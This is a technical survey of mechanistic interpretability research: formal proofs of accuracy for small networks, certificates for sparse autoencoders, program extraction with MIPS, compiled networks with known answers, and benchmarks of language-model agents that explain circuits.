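Max-of-four networks have no feed-forward blocks, which are harder to compress into a short proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied the feed-forward block in networks that add modulo 59 with attention fixed at equal weights. Zhong and colleagues had shown that this block doubles the angle, as the pizza algorithm requires, but only by running the network on every input.

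Yip and colleagues found that the hidden units approximate an integral. At one frequency, write A, B and C for the angles of the inputs a and b and the candidate answer c, and ReLU for the curve that sets negative numbers to zero. The identity is

∫ ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(A + B − C)

with φ running over a full turn. Each hidden unit has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The right-hand side is the trigonometric score, without the pizza's factor for the distance between the inputs.

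The proof bounds the error by splitting off the linear part of ReLU and using the fact that the rest of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2. A rectangle's height can then be wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where the unit sits. This bound depends on the positions and widths of the rectangles but not on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every input.

For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven upper bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Any bound below 100% is somewhat informative, but these are loose because the proof can't account for cancellation between regions with too many rectangles and neighbouring regions with too few. The bounds also apply to the feed-forward block's approximation and don't establish how many sums the network gets right.

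Choosing the formula that best fits a network's outputs can identify the wrong mechanism. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's output scores and the pizza formula explained only 86%, even though the network's equal attention rules out the clock's way of multiplying. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave at twice the main frequency in most hidden units. This wave strengthens the scores when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weak.

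### One check in place of 14,400

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds on the accuracy of networks with a feed-forward layer. They trained 100 small networks to combine pairs of the 120 rearrangements of five items, which gives 14,400 input pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained this task by matrix multiplication, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explained it by cosets. Wu and colleagues found that both rival accounts described real properties of the hidden units but did not capture how the units fit together. In their account, the network uses sets of vectors, and each rearrangement only reorders the vectors within a set. One such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

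If a network followed this account exactly, its score for a candidate z, given inputs x and y, would depend only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. When z is the right answer, this combination is always the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. All 14,400 input pairs are therefore equivalent, so running the idealised network on one pair gives its margin on all of them.

The proof builds this idealised network from the interpretation, finds its margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts a pair as correct only if the margin exceeds the possible difference, as in the example with margins of 5 and 1. The resulting bound therefore holds even if the interpretation is mistaken, though it may be weak.

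The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but the lower bound on accuracy was zero for about half. Wu and colleagues examined those failures and found that many of the networks departed from the proposed mechanism, for instance by leaving out some of the required pairs of vectors. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network.

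However, a bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. A tight bound is much stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues also repeated interventions from the coset study on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Interventions can therefore appear to support a wrong explanation.

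At this scale, the proofs are mainly useful for grading explanations, because saving a second and a half has no practical value and nobody needs a proof that a network can find the largest of four numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a test of whether an explanation found by some other method is both accurate and simple.

### Certificates for parts of language models

Work on language models has mostly proven narrower statements. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a machine-checked theorem to TinyLlama, a small language model, but it measures each block's error on data instead of proving a bound. Even if the theorem is correct, its conclusion may therefore fail on an input outside those data. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a finding about a mechanism in pretrained transformers from one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it, but not beyond it.

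Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to certify that sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins match the models they describe. They first showed that the descriptions are fragile. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the topic of the strongest features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. They then used a verifier to bound the largest difference in any coordinate between a layer's real activations and the stand-in's version of them.

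The bounds for GPT-2 got worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so weakness in the verifier doesn't fully explain the trend. Training an autoencoder with the verifier in the loop reduced the certified difference by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest under paraphrase.

The verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set at each layer from the activations of individual paraphrases. Some combinations of synonyms could produce activations outside that set, which these certificates would not cover.

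### What stops these proofs in a large model

Running every input is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens give about 10^4,699 possible prompts. The shortcuts that avoid this rely on assumptions. The one based on simplified sequences requires attention to act on the output as a plain weighted average. The nonlinear blocks of an ordinary transformer break that argument in principle, so faster computers would not help.

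The symmetry that Wu and colleagues used also fails in principle for language as a whole, because no known transformation turns every prompt into a version of the same case. It might hold for a component that does arithmetic. The integral that Yip and colleagues used requires the hidden units' phases to line up in a particular way, which researchers would have to check in each network. Only 100 of their 151 networks had hidden units whose input and output frequencies all matched.

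The accumulation of errors is harder to classify. Every true statement about a finite network on a finite set of inputs has a proof, so a guarantee is possible in principle. But Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not make the proof short enough to use. They suggest researchers might settle for estimates of typical error, which would be more practical but would not guarantee anything about the worst case.

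Some specifications are also false. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases that Ladner and Althoff made by replacing one word with a synonym, so nobody can prove that its predictions are robust to such swaps. Retraining the model or rebuilding part of it could make the specification true, but the proof would then be about the new model.

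## Using networks with known answers to test automated interpreters

Wu and colleagues could grade an explanation with a proof, but people had to find the explanation first. Large models have too many parts for people to search by hand, so researchers want automated interpreters to find explanations. But researchers can't tell whether an interpreter's explanation is right if nobody understands the network. One way to test an interpreter is to run it on a network whose workings researchers already know.

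The test also needs a standard for a complete explanation. An explanation should give the steps of the computation, not just a label such as "digit neuron". It should be executable, so that a computer can compare it with the network. It should also predict what the network does on inputs unlike those used to find the explanation.

### From a recurrent network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, came close to this standard on small tasks. Their system, MIPS, turns a trained recurrent network into Python code without human help. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a hidden state h along:

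h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the current item, y_i is the output, and f and g are small feed-forward networks.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights. If f is linear apart from a constant, one can change the coordinates of the hidden state h by multiplying it by any invertible matrix, and adjust the other weights so that the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to choose coordinates that interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

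Next, MIPS looks for discrete structure in the hidden states, which often cluster at the points of a skewed grid. In one dimension, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite them as 1.5k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. When the clusters represent bits instead, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four.

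At this point f and g are lookup tables of whole numbers or bits, and a symbolic search finds a short formula for each. For binary addition, MIPS produced the method taught in school, with one variable holding the carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test set. The proof took manual work, but the result satisfies all three requirements.

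Tidying the weights made the programs much easier to read. After tidying, the program for adding the last five numbers stored those numbers and added them up. Without tidying, it contained constants such as 198 and 483, and its variables fed into one another in no obvious pattern.

MIPS found a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The networks had learned all 62, since Michaud and colleagues dropped any task on which training failed. MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for failure. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in a lookup table, and the symbolic search found no formula even though a person could see the rule. In other cases, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored a continuous quantity that did not form clusters. The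 second problem looks more serious for language models, because their arithmetic relies on positions around circles.

The paper also compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, as of January 2024. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is dated, because GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and it was uneven even at the time. GPT-4 Turbo received one ten-item input list and the matching output list, with three attempts, whereas the recurrent networks trained on thousands of examples at every step.

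### Writing the answer into the weights

Like the planted formulas in the KAN experiments, the MIPS benchmark specifies what a network computes but not how it computes it. A stricter test therefore needs networks with the steps of the computation written into their weights.

*KAN 2.0* (2024) describes a compiler that does this. It parses a formula into a tree of operations, moves all the variables down to the input layer, and fills the gaps with edges that pass a value through unchanged. This version of the KAN also has nodes that multiply, so the compiler doesn't have to build products out of squares or logarithms. For the relativistic mass formula

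m = m_0 / √(1 − v²/c²)

five edges are enough. Three of them compute v² and 1/c² and pass m_0 along. After a node has multiplied v² by 1/c², a fourth edge turns the product u into 1/√(1 − u), the fifth passes m_0 along again, and a final node multiplies the two. The compiler handled all 120 equations in the Feynman collection.

*KAN 2.0* presents the compiler as a way to give a network known physics before training it on data, and doesn't use it to test extraction. A freshly compiled network would be a trivial test because it stores the named functions exactly. To make the test harder, a tester could use the same software to add spare nodes and layers and give the new edges nonzero values. She could also replace the exact functions with splines. She would still know the right operator for each original edge, so she could count correct recoveries, which Sovrano and colleagues could not easily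 do with formulas extracted from trained networks. She would have to run the test before any further training, which could change the compiled steps.

Transformers with known answers can be built using Tracr, a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language suited to transformers, into weights, so its users know what every part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that the compiled weights don't look like those of a trained model. A later collection, InterpBench, therefore retrains the models to make their weights and activations look more natural. The retraining keeps each part of the circuit tied to its step in the program and penalises any contribution from the rest of the network.

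### AI agents and the answer key

A simpler test for an AI agent is whether it can reproduce a published analysis. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six circuits from the literature. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and then described the role of each part of a circuit. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, but this turned out to be weak evidence of skill.

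One problem was that Claude, when asked directly, could list the parts of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small and say what each did from memory, without running an experiment. To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on that circuit dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. The drop shows that the agent did not rely on memory alone, but it may have relied on memory to some extent when fewer of the results were shuffled.

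The published answers were also less certain than an answer key should be. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If an agent puts two attention heads in the same group, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On four of five circuits, groupings that did well on this test tended to agree with the experts' groupings. On the fifth, test performance and agreement with the experts were practically unrelated, and the test can't be used to determine whether the swaps or the experts were at fault.

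Planted circuits avoid both problems. Khan and colleagues took 84 models from InterpBench, which do small tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, and used the source programs to label the 163 parts of their circuits. An agent receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. It observes each part, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four language models tested as agents, also score the descriptions. The study uses the lower of their two scores, partly because a judge may favour its own work.

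| Model behind the agent | Role label correct | Description score | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There are only five role labels, and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right for 72 of the 163 parts, or 44%. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best agents earned less than 60% of the available credit for them.

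The agents found it harder to test a part's role than to propose one. In a sample of 17 parts, the hypotheses of the three stronger agents almost always followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code runs failed, while Claude's code usually ran but tested less. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same Claude model. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, so a grader who looked only at the final task description would not have seen how it reached its answer. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

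An agent can do useful work from a network's behaviour alone, without claiming to explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can test an interpreter on weight-sparse transformers without an answer key, because they can measure the effects of single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to work out when individual weights matter. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most, and gave the language model those places with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate predicates, which are short Python functions that return true or false for each position in a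 text. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the chosen predicate is true at the words "import" and "from".

To score a predicate f, they compare four losses. CE_0 is the loss of the intact network, and CE_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, so ΔCE = CE_∅ − CE_0 is the weight's total effect. CE_f is the loss when the weight works only where f is true, and CE_¬f is the loss when it works only where f is false. Then

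recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / ΔCE

inverse(f) = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE_0) / ΔCE

A good predicate has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, and its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. Restoring it where f is true brings the loss down to 2.341, and restoring it everywhere else brings it down only to 2.349. Recovery is then 0.9, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. (Real effects are much smaller. Removing the "import" weight changes the loss by about 0.0004.)

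Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75. A predicate that is always true would get a perfect score, so they reject any that is true at more than half of all positions. A predicate that is true at a random 30% of positions would recover about 30% of the effect and score about 0.3.

Choosing the best of 100 candidates on one piece of text risks overfitting, so they divided the text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose the predicate using one slice, ran a first held-out check on another, and scored the same predicate on the remaining ten for the strictest measure. A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its predicate's average score over those ten slices passed the threshold and was reliably above what an uninformative predicate would get. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed each check.

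| Model | Same text | One held-out slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives another range, 12–31% of a sparse transformer's weights, but this doesn't match any column of the table, and the paper doesn't show how it was calculated. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 abstract of the same work, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, both from one held-out slice. The robust rates are the safest to rely on because they depend least on which text the researchers sampled.

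The dense models are a control here, like the nonsense task for pruning and the untrained network for KAN curves. On the text used to write the predicates, about one dense weight in eight seemed to have a neat description, but almost none of these descriptions held up under repeated testing. A study that reported only the first column would have greatly overstated what the tool could find in dense models.

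The gap between sparse and dense models has more than one possible cause. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes the loss very little, and small effects are hard to measure. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models were robustly interpretable, but the dense models had few high-impact weights to compare them with. Changing the interpreter, the language model that wrote the predicates, also moved the pass rate by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four networks stayed the same.

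An automated interpreter's results also depend on the form of explanation it is allowed to use. One weight in the string-closing circuit affects predictions inside an open string. When the predicates could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When they could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. An interpreter limited to single tokens would have classed a meaningful weight as meaningless, much as a search for waves missed the structure of modular multiplication when the numbers were in the wrong order.

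These predicates are explicit and executable, but they describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. All the held-out text came from the same source as the text used to write the predicates, so nobody knows whether they would hold on unusual inputs.

### Errors that accuracy does not reveal

Known answers have been most useful for finding faults in tools that seemed to work. A transcoder replaces a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output from a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a cross-layer transcoder on a toy model with hand-set weights.

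The model receives four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false. It has to decide whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer has four hidden units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and d are true and b and c are false, then e and h are both 1, so i is 1. If a and b are both true, then e and f are 0, so i is at most 0.

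The transcoder reproduced the model's outputs for all 16 possible inputs, but used no features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. It therefore left out the connection between the layers, even though cutting that connection in the real model destroys the answer.

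The training objective rewards this shortcut because it penalizes every active feature but adds little or no penalty when an already active feature writes to another layer. In the example above, an accurate account needs three active features, for e, h and i, while the lookup table needs one. An ordinary transcoder for each layer can't use this shortcut, because its features write only to their own layer.

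A lookup table is unusually small when there are only 16 inputs, so the fault could be rarer in a language model. The evidence from language models is preliminary. In a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and this pattern did not appear with separate transcoders. The shortcut would produce such a pattern, but nobody has a known circuit for GPT-2 to check it against.

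Even a transcoder confined to one layer can invent a mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, used a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Transcoders trained on random inputs recovered this solution easily. Olah then made a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed a feature that detected this input and produced its whole output. The original model treats each number separately and has no unit for that input. The extra feature helped the transcoder only by letting it handle a common input with fewer active features.

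Olah could remove the fault because he knew the right answer. A small change to x_1 affects only y_1 in the real model, but in the transcoder it also affected y_2 and y_3 through the memorised feature. He added a penalty for differences between the two in how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. The memorised feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. Without a known answer, it would have been hard to tell that the feature was wrong, since language models presumably do memorise some of their training data.

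### Can a test on a clean network be trusted?

Both toy models leave out superposition. In the Boolean model, each of the nine quantities has its own direction, and Olah postpones the case where the model has too few hidden units for the task. He also expects superposition to blur the responses that his penalty is meant to match. An interpreter could therefore pass both tests and still fail on a dense transformer.

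A tool that scores explanations of single weights can work as designed and still fail on a dense model, because a single weight can be the wrong unit to explain in that network. Suppose a weight matters equally for digits and for speech verbs. A predicate for digits alone accounts for half the weight's effect and its inverse accounts for the other half, so the predicate scores 0.5 and fails. A predicate that mentions both uses could pass, but if the weight has ten unrelated uses, no short predicate will.

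Besides superposition, clean networks lack backup parts and parts that carry information about the answer without affecting it. The ten-part circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers has both, and Khan and colleagues also ran their agents on it. Human judges rated the descriptions as follows.

| Model behind the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
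| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini described the planted circuits best, by a small margin, and identified the most tasks. In Llama, however, it often mistook a part that correlated with the answer for one that caused it. The Llama test covered only one circuit, but it is direct evidence that a ranking from clean networks can be reversed on a natural one. The planted circuits had two parts on average, so an agent had little opportunity to make this mistake in them.

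One reply is to make the test networks gradually more like ordinary ones and see where a tool starts to fail. Researchers have tried this only in large steps. InterpBench moves from compiled weights to more natural ones, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, finding a drop from 9.6% in the sparse model to 1.5% in the dense one. Testing intermediate levels of sparsity would show whether the decline is gradual, but not what causes it, because nobody knows how many of the dense model's weights have a short description to find.

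Adding superposition to a network with a known answer could separate these possibilities. A researcher could compile a program into a model that gives each feature its own direction, then compress those directions into fewer dimensions and retrain the model until it works again. She would know which features were present and what each step did with them, and could raise the number of features per dimension until the interpreter failed. She would also have to check that the retrained model still followed the original program, or the answer key would be wrong. None of the interpreter tests described above varies superposition this way.

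The other reply is to hide the basis, and here MIPS provides a working example. Training leaves a recurrent network's hidden state in arbitrary coordinates, and MIPS has to find better ones before it can write a readable program. Its main method works only when the hidden state updates by a linear rule plus a constant. A tester could set a similar problem for a compiled transformer without normalisation layers by rotating its residual stream. If Q is a rotation and Qᵀ undoes it, she replaces the stream h with Qh and the weights that read from it with W_in Qᵀ. The hidden units then receive

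W_in Qᵀ Q h = W_in h

exactly as before. If she also rotates everything that writes to the stream, and adjusts the attention and output weights to match, the model behaves identically. An interpreter that depends on readable coordinates will now fail, and one that looks for directions should not.

A hidden rotation is still an easier problem than superposition. Some rotation will give each of three features its own coordinate if they lie at right angles in three dimensions, but no rotation can do that for six features in the same space. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to dense models once researchers find a better basis for the weights. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which Goodfire published, is one candidate, and a compiled model with known superposition would be a good place to try it.
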